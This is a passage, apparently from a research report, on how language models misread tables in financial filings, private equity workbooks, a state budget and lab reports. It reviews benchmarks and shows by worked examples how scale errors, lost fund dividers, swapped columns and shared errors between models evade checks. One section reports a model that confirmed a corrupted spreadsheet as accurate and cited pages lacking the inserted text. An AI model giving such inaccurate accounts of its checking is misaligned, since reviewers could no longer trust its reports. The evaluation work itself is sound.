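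Or say the same company made a pre-tax profit of $525 million and had a current tax expense of $105 million, or 20%. If the model takes only the figures in the tax note to be in thousands, the expense becomes $105,000 and the tax rate 0.02%. Some profitable companies pay almost no tax, so a reader might accept the figure and even cite it as tax avoidance. Markelevich also gives current income tax expense as the example of a figure from the notes, where the model made the most errors in text and HTML.

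When revenue is added up across many companies, someone would investigate a total inflated by a thousandfold error in one figure, but probably not a total lowered by one. If 100 companies each have revenue of $4.2 billion, dividing one company's figure by a thousand lowers the total by about 1%. If they each have revenue of $4.2 million, multiplying one figure by a thousand makes the total about 11 times the correct amount.

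Some unit errors are much smaller than a factor of a thousand. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on SEC filings, puts currency mismatches in the same category as confusing millions with billions. Mistaking euros for dollars might change a figure by 10% or 20%, no more than many companies' revenue changes in a year.

### When errors follow company size

In the 5,000 reports, the model made more mistakes with large companies than with small ones. It also did worse with companies that had more business segments, operated in more regions or scored higher on a measure of accounting complexity. Markelevich pointed out to Lugo that users are likely to care most about the large companies. An error rate that counts every report equally therefore understates the problem for an investor whose money is mostly in large firms.

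The pattern of errors does more harm to research than the average error rate. Random errors mostly add noise, but errors that depend on company size can create a false result. In a hypothetical sample of 100 large and 100 small companies, every company has a true price-to-sales ratio of 2. A model misreads the revenue of six large companies and two small ones, so their ratios come out as 2,000. The averages, about 122 for the large companies and 42 for the small ones, are obviously wrong. But researchers commonly cap extreme values before analysis, and a cap of 10 reduces the averages to 2.48 and 2.16. Both now look plausible, and together they wrongly suggest that investors pay 15% more for a dollar of sales at a large company.

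LeCompte's *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text* describes a paper by William Grieser and colleagues, *LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error*, which examines how models leave out or insert information when they extract measurements from text, and whether the results are closer to new data or to a biased filter.

Studies of AI forecasts can miss table-reading errors if they start from clean data. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 predicted the direction of companies' future earnings better than human analysts did. They gave the model standardised statements, so it never had to find the figures in a filing or work out their scale. Edward Li and colleagues tested a task closer to everyday use. According to Mirova's *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, they had GPT extract the figures from 7,114 earnings press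 releases before forecasting the next year's earnings per share. Any figure GPT misreads can then end up in the forecast.

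## FinSheet-Bench: private equity spreadsheets with several funds on one sheet

A private equity fund collects money from investors, buys companies and tries to sell them at a profit some years later. Most managers run several funds, one after another. Before investors commit money to the next fund, they study what the manager bought with the earlier ones, usually in an Excel workbook with no XBRL labels or standard layout. FinSheet-Bench, which Ravnik and colleagues published in March 2026, tests how well models answer questions about such workbooks.

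### How two funds become one

Here is a small invented workbook after conversion to comma-separated text, with values in millions of dollars:

```
Company,"Entry
date","Entry
value","Exit
date"
Fund I,,,
Alder,2016-03-01,100,2021-06-30
Birch,2017-05-15,120,2022-09-30
Cedar,2018-02-20,140,
Fund II,,,
Damson,2021-04-12,300,
Elm,2022-10-03,340,
```

The first four lines are one row of headings, because three of the headings have a line break inside the cell. The entry value is what the whole business was worth when the fund bought it. The "Fund I" and "Fund II" rows are dividers. Each applies to every company below it until the next divider, and the company rows don't include the fund's name. A blank exit date means that the fund still owns the company.

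When the sheet is read correctly, Fund I has an average entry value of 120 and Fund II has an average of 320. If the second divider is lost, the two funds merge into one with an average of 200.

The manager sold two of three small companies and then moved on to much larger ones, none of which it has sold. An investor who sees only the merged result would conclude that this manager buys companies worth about $200 million and has already sold two out of five. Anyone considering Fund III would want to know whether success with $120 million companies carries over to $320 million ones, but the merged figures give no reason to ask. Yet every company and every value behind the $200 million figure matches the sheet.

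A model can also misplace the boundary between funds by one company. If it counts Damson in Fund I, the averages come out as 165 and 340, which look just as reasonable.

### How the test works

Ravnik and colleagues started from eight real workbooks that fund managers had sent to family offices, which invest for wealthy families. They kept the layouts but invented new companies and people, and multiplied the numbers by random factors. They left cells blank where a blank meant the fund hadn't yet sold the company. The researchers then added rows, producing eight files with 34 to 152 companies each.

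They also made two variants of each file, for a total of 24. Each variant has about a third fewer rows and a different layout. In some, the fund names are in divider rows instead of their own column. Others have split columns, extra blank columns or new summary rows, and one misspells a fund as "Fdund II".

The 16 question templates range from "How many funds are there?" to the median ratio of net debt to EBITDA (a common measure of yearly earnings). Three templates concern a particular company or fund, and the researchers used up to three examples of each per file. In total, each of ten model configurations from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received 501 questions. Each question came with the whole workbook as text and a short instruction, and the models couldn't run code.

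The conversion to text removes merged cells and formatting, along with row numbers and column letters. A formula becomes its last stored result, so a subtotal no longer shows which rows it adds up. Number formats disappear, so $1.2M becomes 1200000.0. One variant has each fund's name in a tall merged cell beside its companies, with a different background colour for each fund. In the text, the name appears next to the first company only, and the other companies have a blank beside them.

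### The March 2026 results

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 82.4% of its answers correct. GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 80.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 80.2%. Each model got about 500 questions, so differences this small could be due to chance. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored lowest, at 24.8%, partly because some files were too long for it.

Even at the best score, about one answer in six is wrong. Ravnik and colleagues note that with this many errors, review may take almost as much work as manual extraction. They cite 97% accuracy as a typical requirement for automated financial work, but this is a rule of thumb from practitioners. They don't report how well human analysts do on the same questions.

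The models averaged 86.2% accuracy on the easiest file and 48.6% on the largest, which has 152 companies in eight funds. Scores on the largest file varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82%, about the same as its overall score, while GPT-5.2 with reasoning and Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking each got 55%. The file has only 22 questions, so the gap between 82% and 55% is six answers.

The average also seems to include GPT-3.5-Turbo, although the file is almost three times as long as that model can accept. A score of 48.6% matches 107 correct answers out of 220, the total for ten models. With nine models the total would be 198, and no whole number of correct answers would give 48.6%. If GPT-3.5-Turbo got every question wrong, the other nine models averaged 54%.

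For the top three models, file length accounts for only about 30% of the variation in accuracy. A file with just 34 companies averaged 56.8% accuracy, and a variant with about 72 companies averaged 49.5%, nearly as low as the largest file. In that family of files, some entries are labeled "Fund I & II", so even a person would have to decide where they belong.

### Misread structure or failed arithmetic?

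| Question type | Example | All models | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lookup | Is this company realized or unrealized? | 89.1% | 93.6% |
| List | List all companies in the newest fund | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| Filter | Which funds have unrealized investments? | 70.9% | 84.1% |
| Sorting | List all companies by entry EBITDA | 37.5% | 79.2% |
| Sums, averages and extremes | What is the average entry value per fund? | 53.7% | 76.2% |
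| Counting | How many companies are in each fund? | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| Median | What is the median net debt/EBITDA? | 19.6% | 33.3% |

Ravnik and colleagues think failures of reasoning and calculation matter more than those caused by the conversion to text, citing the low scores for sorting, counting and medians. However, the benchmark marks only final answers, so it can't show whether a wrong average came from including the wrong companies or from adding up the right ones incorrectly. At least eight of the 16 templates depend on knowing which fund a company belongs to.

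Some questions separate the two causes better than others. Four of the five best models were right every time when asked for a named company's entry value, so they could evidently find the correct row and column despite the multi-line headings. But even top models reached only 83% accuracy on the number of funds. No file has more than nine funds, so arithmetic is unlikely to explain these errors. GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave the correct number of companies per fund 74% of the time. When it was wrong, it may have miscounted or put the boundary between funds in the wrong place.

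The top three models scored 43 points lower on median ratios than on averages per fund, although a median ratio shouldn't require more knowledge of fund boundaries. Much of that gap is probably due to failed calculation, since the model has to divide two numbers for every company, sort the results and find the middle one, all without a calculator.

Reasoning modes also raised scores, from 57.7% to 80.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 66.7% to 80.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models received the same text in both modes, so it must have contained enough information to answer the questions they got right only with reasoning.

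Evidence from outside spreadsheets also suggests that calculation is a separate problem. In *Beyond Isolated Dots*, Zhong, Mo and colleagues (2025) had models build tables from long documents, including Chinese companies' annual reports. In the cells they filled in, the models scored 84% to 91% for copying numbers and 44% to 59% for financial calculations such as growth rates. If a growth rate needs two copied figures and errors are independent, copying mistakes alone would still leave roughly 71% to 83% of the rates correct. The rest of the shortfall would have to come from errors in the formula or the arithmetic.

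### What divider rows did to the scores

One family of files comes close to an experiment on divider rows:

| Version | How the sheet shows the funds | Companies | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2_A | A fund column | 89 | 69.5% |
| 2_B | Divider rows | About 59 | 55.2% |
| 2_C | Divider rows, with averages under each fund | About 59 | 86.2% |

Version C was the easiest file in the benchmark even though it also lost its fund column. This weakens Ravnik and colleagues' suggestion that models did badly on version B because of changes such as removing that column.

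The averages may explain the difference. They mark where each fund ends and turn some calculations into lookups, since a model asked for a fund's average entry value can copy it from the sheet. Two other variants with added summary rows for each fund also scored higher than both other versions of the same file. A third variant with such rows did worse than a version that had kept its fund column. This evidence is not conclusive, because the versions differ in other ways. Version B, for instance, also lost its separate exit and current-value columns.

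For the invented sheet, this would mean adding a line under Cedar with its average, 120, and one under Elm with its average, 320. A model could then answer correctly without grouping the companies by fund. It might still fail on a question whose answer isn't already on the sheet, such as how many companies each fund has sold.

### Lenient marking and other limits

The marking accepts numerical answers that are up to 5% off, which can hide misreadings of a table's structure. Suppose a fund has 20 companies with an average entry value of 120, and a model wrongly includes a company with an entry value of 240 from the next fund. The model's average would be 125.7, which is 4.8% too high but would still be marked correct.

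A list, or an answer with one value per fund, can pass if about three quarters of its entries match. The program also ignores the order of a list, even when the question asks for a sorted one. Some answers may therefore have passed with the right companies in the wrong order.

When these rules couldn't determine whether an answer was right, two AI models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, compared it with the correct one. The models graded about 48% of all answers and agreed on 93.1% of those. The researchers reviewed the 161 disagreements by hand. They don't mention checking the answers on which the models agreed, so shared mistakes could remain.

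Other design choices probably lowered the scores. Every model got the same minimal prompt and a text version of a document designed to be read visually. An analyst who uploads the workbook to a current AI product would usually get a model that can run code and perhaps look at an image of the sheet.

Five of the six researchers work at Qubera, a Zurich company founded in 2025. According to startup.ch's *Qubera AG*, the company is developing AI due diligence for investments of this kind and already has data extraction software in operation. The paper concludes that a model on its own isn't enough, which suits a company that builds systems around models. But it doesn't test Qubera's own product or claim that the product does better.

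### Newer models that can run code

Ravnik and colleagues left testing models with code tools to future work. The nearest recent test is *GDP.xlsx*, by Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026). It has 70 questions that professionals wrote about complete workbooks and data files, but only six are about finance and investing. The models had up to an hour per attempt and could write Python, recalculate sheets and, if they accept images, view pictures from the workbook.

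Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing 38.3% of its attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top model on FinSheet-Bench, passed about 10%.

These scores aren't comparable with the 82.4% on FinSheet-Bench. The professionals chose work that AI models had already failed at, and an answer passes only if it meets all of its criteria, about 11 on average. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one 92% of the time would pass about 40% of attempts.

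Still, the failures show that code tools don't ensure a complete reading. In 21 of the tasks, the answer depends on layout or features such as colours, comments and strikethrough. Garre and colleagues point out that the usual way to load a workbook into Python keeps the values but drops most of these features. One task was to list the tenancies with a discount about to end or a usable break clause. Muse Spark 1.3 listed six of the nine. The other three qualified only through break clauses on a separate worksheet, where a filter hid one of the three.

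Code can also do correct arithmetic on the wrong cells. On the invented sheet, a program that deletes rows without an entry value, a routine cleaning step, also deletes both dividers. It then correctly calculates the average of the five remaining values as 200.

*AIDABench* (2026) describes a model that had to find one number under a heading that ran over several rows. The model looked for the headings in the wrong row, and its code failed repeatedly. It then took a value from an unrelated summary and answered 4,000 instead of the correct 800.

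Several studies suggest that such errors are common when models write code for complicated tables. In the failures that *ASTRA* (2026) examined, the model misread the table's structure in 12 cases when it wrote code and in 3 when it read the table as text. The code often treated a nested table as flat and skipped a parent heading. *Table-r1* (2025) found that writing code worked better than reading the text for flat tables, but worse for tables with a hierarchy.

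That a program runs without an error message is therefore weak evidence that its answer is right. *GRIPS* (2026) analysed wrong answers from models that wrote database queries. Only about 3% came from failures such as an empty query. Queries that referred to the wrong thing, such as the wrong column, filter or part of the table, made up 54% of the errors on one set of questions and 65% on another.

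### Reading first and calculating afterwards

Ravnik and colleagues propose having a model first identify the headings, the columns and the boundaries between funds, then extract one company at a time into a plain table. An ordinary program would calculate all the sums, averages and medians. For a workbook with 100 companies, this method takes about 100 requests to the model. Asking for each of 1,500 cells separately would cost roughly $100 and take more than two hours if the requests ran one after another.

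They haven't tested this design. It should remove most arithmetic errors, but it relies on almost perfect lookups. The perfect scores on entry values come from about 70 questions per model, and a model with a true error rate of 4% could still get 70 in a row right by chance. At that rate, about 60 of the 1,500 cells would be wrong. The design also starts by finding the fund boundaries, which even the best models often got wrong, and a mistake there would affect every calculation for the funds involved.

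Two other studies tested ways to improve the reading step. Smoleń (2026), in *Q&A on Any Spreadsheet Requires Interpreting Its Grid Structure*, trained small models to label each cell as a value, a total or a heading at a certain level. The software then wrote out every row with its full headings before passing it to a language model. On 480 questions, a human judge gave the answers an average of 3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.43 for the best existing method. Scores improved on complicated layouts but not on simple flat tables. When people made the labels, the average rose only to 4.01, so many answers were flawed even with nearly perfect knowledge of the structure.

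Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Real-World Spreadsheet Understanding with Multi-Agent Multi-Format Reasoning*, had a model describe the sheet's structure and then check that description against images and a second text version of the sheet before answering. On a set of questions from Excel forums, the system solved 38.2%, compared with 35.3% for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The two systems use different models, so it isn't clear how much of this small lead comes from checking the structure.

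A separate reading step also lets people inspect its result before the program calculates anything. The largest file in FinSheet-Bench has 152 companies but only eight funds, so an analyst could check the fund names, and the first and last company in each fund, against the original workbook in a few minutes. This would catch a lost divider but not a wrong value in one of the rows.

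## Checking an extraction by totals or by a second model

Printed totals let software test an extraction even if nobody has a correct version to compare it with. Aggarwal and colleagues used this check when they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the 2020–21 budget of the Indian state of Karnataka from seven PDF volumes (1,054 pages). Many documents lack such totals, and some errors leave the sums unchanged. The usual alternative is a second model, which either checks the first one's output or repeats the extraction so that software can compare the two results.

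### The Karnataka budget and its nested totals

The budget sorts spending under six nested levels of account heads, from broadest to narrowest: major, sub-major, minor, sub, detailed and object. The amounts are in four columns: the accounts for 2018–19, the budget and the revised estimate for 2019–20, and the budget for 2020–21.

The researchers first gave the model the whole document and an explanation of Indian government accounting. The model designed a column layout for each kind of table and wrote its own extraction instructions from sample pages. It then went through the budget page by page, with the data from the previous page as context. The raw output had some values in the wrong columns, so a cleaning program used each row's type (heading, data or total) to move them back.

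Software then ran two kinds of arithmetic check. One added up the object heads under a detailed head and compared the sum with the total. The other compared a minor head's total in two tables of the budget.

| Check | Number run | Passed | Pass rate | Range across the volumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object heads against the detailed head's total | 1,634 | 1,304 | 80% | 74–85% |
| Minor head's total in two places | 677 | 648 | 96% | 93–98% |
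| Both kinds | 2,311 | 1,952 | 84% | 81–88% |

One failure in the log is on page 3 of the first volume, at a line labeled "Total 09" under major head 2039:

| Column | Does the sum match the total? |
|---|---|
| Accounts 2018–19 | Yes |
| Budget 2019–20 | No |
| Revised 2019–20 | No |
| Budget 2020–21 | Yes |

The check counts as failed although two of the four columns add up. A dropped row would normally make all four columns wrong. Swapping one item's budget and revised figures would make only these two fail, one too high and the other too low by the same amount. Two misread digits could also produce this pattern. The published log entry doesn't include the amounts, so the only way to identify the error is to check the page.

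Aggarwal and colleagues also compared the hierarchy of account heads between tables. It was identical in 74% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the volume. They had no correct version of the budget to compare against, so they couldn't measure how many figures were right. Karnataka's files contained no scanned pages or mixed number formats, both of which occur in other states' budgets.

### From a pass rate to the accuracy of single figures

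A pass rate of 84% doesn't mean that 16% of the figures are wrong, because one wrong cell is enough to fail a whole check. Suppose a check covers nine items and their total in four columns, or 40 cells. If errors are independent and each cell is right with probability *p*, the check passes with probability *p* to the power of 40:

```
p^40 = 0.84
p    = 0.84^(1/40) = 0.996
```

About 99.6% of the cells would then be right. This figure depends on the number of cells in each check, which the paper doesn't give. With 12 cells per check, the same pass rate would mean that 98.6% are right.

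The number of cells may also explain why the two kinds of check had such different pass rates. Comparing one total in two places involves only eight cells if the check covers all four columns. A 96% pass rate over eight cells and an 80% pass rate over 40 cells imply almost the same accuracy per cell, between 99.4% and 99.5%. The model may therefore have read both kinds of figure equally well.

But errors in tables often aren't independent, since a shifted row puts several values in the wrong place at once. In the extreme case, where every cell in every failed check is wrong, only 84% of the cells would be right. All these estimates assume that the checks that passed contain no errors.

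### Errors that leave every sum intact

A column still adds up if the errors in its items together equal the error in its total. One wrong figure on its own always breaks the sum, which makes totals very good at catching a single misread digit. Several wrong figures can cancel out. Suppose the invented company's income statement also had a line for total operating expenses, 5,570 in 2025 and 5,425 in 2024. Each of these versions of the 2025 column would pass:

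| Extraction | Staff | Licence fees | Total | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4,310 | 1,260 | 5,570 | |
| Two rows change places | 1,260 | 4,310 | 5,570 | The same items in another table |
| The years change places | 4,085 | 1,340 | 5,425 | Last year's report |
| Thousands become millions | 4,310 million | 1,260 million | 5,570 million | A figure from outside the accounts, such as the head count |
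| Two digits are wrong | 4,370 | 1,200 | 5,570 | Comparing each figure with the page |

Two misread digits rarely offset each other exactly, but the other three errors always cancel out, and each results from a single mistake. Checking totals therefore works least well against structural misreadings and scale errors, which are also the errors that look most plausible to a reader. It does catch some structural misreadings. For example, if all the values in the original income statement slip by one row, revenue minus costs no longer equals profit.

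Karnataka's second check can catch some swapped figures. If the model had swapped the totals of two minor heads in one table, they would no longer have matched the other table. The object heads had no second table to compare against, so the model could have swapped the figures for two of them within a column without failing any check. All 2,311 checks could also have passed if the model had swapped the budget and revised columns throughout the document.

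A correct extraction can also fail a sum check because of rounding. In a table shown in thousands, rounding can change each of nine items and their total by up to 0.5, so the printed total can differ from the sum of the printed items by as much as 5. A program that accepts a difference of 5 will miss many wrong last digits.

Aggarwal and colleagues want a future version of their system to repeat the extraction until the checks pass. This would probably fix many errors, but passing would be weaker evidence that the extraction is correct, since a model can make a column add up by changing the wrong figure. In Nandula's test on company filings, telling models which check they had failed never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed.

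### FinVerBench: checkers that flag everything

Company accounts contain many relationships that a checker can test. For example, assets equal liabilities plus equity, and net income on the income statement should match the figure on the cash flow statement. Panda (*FINVERBENCH*, 2026) used data from the annual reports of 43 large US companies to test how well a fixed program and several language models find errors in such accounts. Panda changed one value by 0.5% to 20% in each faulty version.

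The program checked 15 relationships. It raised no false alarms, because Panda had chosen relationships that hold exactly in the correct accounts, but it found only 52.8% of the 1,942 errors. It caught all the errors that broke a link between two statements, but only 31% of those in sums within a statement and 14% of those in comparisons with the previous year. At the strictest setting, the size of an error made little difference, because the program caught any change to a figure covered by one of the relationships and missed changes to all other figures.

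With 30 relationships, the program found every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts. Some of the extra rules work only if the accounts are complete, and Panda's versions were shortened. One rule required capital expenditure to equal all cash spent on investing, but companies also spend cash on acquisitions, which the shortened accounts left out.

A model with some knowledge of accounting might recognise that a sum isn't supposed to match. Panda gave models 43 correct sets of accounts and 62 with an error, along with a checklist of relationships to test. These are some of the 14 completed runs:

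| Checker | Errors found | Correct accounts flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Program with 15 rules | 52% | 0% |

Nine of the 14 runs flagged at least 95% of the correct accounts, and seven of those flagged everything. A checker that flags everything finds all errors but doesn't save any work. If 5 of 100 sets of accounts contained an error, a reviewer using GPT-4.1 would have to check about 96 of the 100 to find the five.

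In 39 of its 41 false alarms, GPT-4.1 did the arithmetic correctly but wrongly flagged a real difference as an error. For Cisco, it added cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a mismatch with the $35.0 billion total for current assets. The rest of the current assets were in items that the shortened accounts didn't list.

The checklist probably encouraged this mistake because it presented simplified sums as if they should always hold. The false alarm rates may be much lower with better instructions, but Panda hasn't compared the models on a second prompt he wrote that warns them about missing items. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 got all 105 cases right with the same checklist.

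Even that perfect score was partly due to a flaw in the test. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions. When Panda rounded the changed values, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 13 of the 62 errors, and its detection rate fell from 100% to 79%. It still raised no false alarms, but the test had only 43 correct cases, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

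Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later version of the same model, flagged every correct set of accounts. A company that uses a model as a checker therefore has to test it again after each upgrade, even if the new version is better at most other tasks.

Panda's changed values are more like misread digits than structural misreadings, and the models were given only the accounts, with no source page for comparison. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can perform a reconciliation check, with some judgment about when a sum should match. It can't show whether a model would detect that two columns had been swapped.

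In *FinRule-Bench* (Malarkkan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), models did well when they had to check a table against one accounting rule, but much worse when they had to work out which of several rules a table broke or find several violations at once. Most of their mistakes were violations they missed or placed in the wrong record. Asking about one rule at a time should help, but an ordinary program can usually check a precisely stated rule more cheaply.

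### Searching long documents for errors

Other tests ask models to find errors anywhere in a document. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents FinED-Bench, a set of 973 mostly Chinese financial documents with 4,123 planted errors. Some errors are simple, such as a date of 31 April. Finding others requires reasoning across the document, as when a report's text gives growth as 10.9% but the table below it shows 5.7%.

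Of the models, GPT-4o did best, with an overall F1 score of 48.3%. F1 combines the share of errors a checker finds with the share of its flags that are right. GPT-4o found 57% of the reasoning errors, but only 28% of its flags in that category were right, for an F1 of 38.0%. It once flagged 2025 as an impossible year in a sentence about a first-quarter 2025 report. People scored higher overall, at 63.6%, because they raised far fewer false alarms, although they also missed many errors.

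Longer documents made the task much harder. The best score was about 60% on industry research reports, which are short, and below 10% on bond prospectuses. GPT-4o may have had an advantage, since the researchers used it to write the planted errors and filter out unsuitable ones.

These results are weak evidence about current models, because He and colleagues ran the GPT models in May 2025. They also left out balance sheets and income statements, since checking those often requires a company's historical data. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on long technical documents in which experts had inserted an inconsistency by hand. GPT-5 found 64% of the inserted inconsistencies.

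Researchers at Kensho, a technology company owned by S&P Global, report in *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* that leading models also found errors that the documents' authors had missed. Experts told the company that reviewing just the tables in an annual report takes about four hours. A model that misses a third of the errors can still be useful as an extra check, provided nobody assumes a document is correct because the model found no errors.

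### A model that approved swapped rows and columns

Comparing an extraction with its source is a different task from looking for contradictions within a document. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare extractions with their sources in autumn 2024. That model is now several generations old, so its detection rate is out of date, but the way it failed is still instructive.

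One of the researchers had copied passages and publication details from ten documents into a spreadsheet for a review of planning policy and health. Claude called the extraction accurate and suggested small changes. The verdict was reasonable, since a second person had found no significant errors either.

The researchers then planted errors in the spreadsheet and asked again, telling the model to compare the spreadsheet carefully with the documents. Claude found 2 of the 39 errors.

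| Planted error | What the model found |
|---|---|
| Wrong publication date in all ten documents | 1 of 10 |
| Wrong type of policy objective in seven documents | None |
| Contents of two columns exchanged, and contents of rows exchanged (40 cells affected) | None |
| Four random sentences inserted | 1 of 4 |

Claude confirmed the 40 cells as correct and cited page numbers for them. For the swapped columns, the cited page can contain the text even though the entry is wrong, for example when a policy's weaknesses are listed under its strengths. For two of the inserted sentences, Claude cited pages that didn't contain them.

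The model gave almost the same verdict on the correct spreadsheet as on the corrupted one, so its approval was almost no evidence that a spreadsheet was correct. Nobody would have known this without planting the errors. A company can test its own checker the same way, by swapping two columns in a copy of a finished extraction and seeing whether the checker flags the swap.

The trial was small, and the task was made harder by having the model check five documents at a time against long passages of text. A current model that checks one table at a time would probably do better. But neither Panda nor He and colleagues deliberately swapped columns in their tests, so their results can't confirm this.

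### When agreement between two models means something

The other way to use a second model is independent double extraction, in which both models extract the data separately and their answers are compared. The more often the models make the same mistakes, the weaker a match is as evidence that the answer is correct.

Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 figures wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about ten figures, and they might give the same wrong answer on one of those. Now suppose half of each model's errors come from confusing layouts that mislead both models in the same way:

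| Result for 1,000 figures | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree and are right | 810 | 853 |
| Models agree and are wrong | 1 | 50 |
| Models disagree | 189 | 97 |

The models are equally accurate in both cases, but when they share errors, the comparison misses 50 wrong figures instead of one. The extraction also seems to have gone better, because the models agree more often and leave fewer differences to resolve.

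Models do share errors in practice. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extracted 384 fields from eight studies of repeat knee ligament surgery in young patients. Both were fully correct on 315 fields, or 82%. GPT-5.2 got 25 fields wrong and Gemini got 21 wrong. If these errors were independent, we would expect both models to be wrong on only one or two of the same fields, but both were wrong on 15. Both also gave incomplete answers on another 28 fields, and the researchers counted nearly all of these as agreement.

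Errors in the details of patients and operations often came from assigning a surgical technique to the first operation when it belonged to the repeat, or vice versa. Two models could easily make the same structural mistake when a study describes both operations side by side. The paper doesn't report how often the models' wrong answers were identical.

A reconciliation check also reveals an error in the paper. The paper reports that at least one model was fully correct on 365 fields (95.1%), but the categories in its results table add up to 339 (88.3%).

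Agreement among more models is stronger evidence that an answer is right, but the models can still all make the same mistake. Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, compared four models on 22 facts from each of 91 articles about AI in brain imaging. All four gave the same answer for 46% of the items. Judged by meaning, 95.3% of these unanimous answers were right, compared with 72.7% when only three models agreed. All four gave the same wrong answer on 43 items.

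The kind of fact mattered as much as the number of models that agreed. Under stricter marking, which also rejects some answers that differ only in wording, unanimous answers were marked correct 96.6% of the time for simple facts and 38.1% of the time for complex ones. The 38.1% figure comes from only 21 items. All four models worked from the same converted text, so any error in the conversion would have reached all of them.

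Checking for agreement between two models seems to work best against invented values. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review article, describes an earlier test in which using both GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus reduced the rate of invented content from about 2.5% to 0.25%. Two models are unlikely to make up the same number, but they could both misread the same misleading heading.

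The choice of models matters too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so better models won't necessarily make better checks on each other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to difficult science questions. Among four pairs of models, when at least one answer was wrong, both models gave the same wrong answer between 2% and 47% of the time, depending on the pair.

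A majority vote can do worse than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed usually chose the same wrong option. These were legal questions with a few fixed options, so the figures don't carry over directly to tables. In a finance example from FinVerBench, the seven models that flagged everything agreed on all 105 cases, so a vote among them would have rejected every correct set of accounts.

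Comparing two extractions is more likely to reveal errors if they start from different versions of the document. Two models that receive the comma-separated version of the invented company's income statement must fill the same gaps, while a model that reads an image of the page still has the original layout. For a company filing, software could compare a figure from the page with its XBRL record.

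Checking totals and using a second model can each catch some errors that the other misses. A sum catches a misread digit even if both models misread it, and a second model can catch two swapped rows, which leave the total unchanged, if it reads them correctly. Neither check helps with the pasted transplant table that Mehrotra and colleagues described. Two models could both read its misplaced triglyceride value as glucose, and blood values like these have no total to check against.

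## Laboratory reports and prescriptions: values tied to the wrong test, date or drug

Unlike the items in a company's accounts, most results in a laboratory report can't be checked against a total. The few exceptions include the percentages of the different white blood cells, which should add up to 100.

Each result also needs more labels than most figures in accounts do: the name of the test, a unit, the date of the sample and a reference range, which is the span of values the laboratory considers normal. Many reports flag results outside that range, usually with H or L.

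Losing a result's unit, reference range or test name can change what the number means. A vitamin D level of 30 ng/mL is adequate by many guidelines, but 30 nmol/L is equivalent to only 12 ng/mL, which is low. A result paired with the reference range from the next row may look abnormal when it isn't. ALT and AST, two liver enzymes, usually appear on neighbouring lines with the same unit and similar ranges, so the results don't look odd if their values are swapped.

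### How two swapped dates hide failing kidneys

Here are some results for an invented patient, a 60-year-old man who weighs 72 kg. Today is 1 December.

| Test | 3 November | 1 December | Unit | Reference range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 1.0 | 2.1 H | mg/dL | 0.7–1.3 |
| Urea nitrogen | 15 | 41 H | mg/dL | 7–20 |
| Potassium | 4.2 | 5.6 H | mmol/L | 3.5–5.1 |

Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. A level that doubles within a month is a warning that the kidneys are failing. If a model swaps the dates of the two results, the patient seems to have recovered from an earlier problem.

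The swap also affects drug doses. Doctors and pharmacists often estimate how well the kidneys clear a drug with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which for men is:

```
clearance = (140 - age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

correct:    80 × 72 / (72 × 2.1) = 38 mL per minute
swapped:    80 × 72 / (72 × 1.0) = 80 mL per minute
```

Suppose a drug's label recommends 500 mg, but only 250 mg if clearance is below 50. With the dates swapped, the patient gets twice the recommended dose of a drug that his kidneys can't remove properly. His true clearance may be lower than 38, because the formula assumes a stable creatinine level and his may still be rising.

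Doulcet and colleagues rate exchanged column headings as a critical error, but this one lacks the usual signs. All six numbers are on the page, each with the right test, unit and range. The H flags moved with their values, so a program that compares flags with ranges finds nothing wrong. The other two tests seem to confirm the recovery because their dates were swapped too. The column order doesn't reveal the error either, since some laboratories print the newest results first and others print them last.

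A check against the hospital's own records would reveal the swap if the hospital did the November test itself, but there may be nothing to check against if the patient brought the report from another clinic.

### MedRepBench: five fields from 1,925 reports

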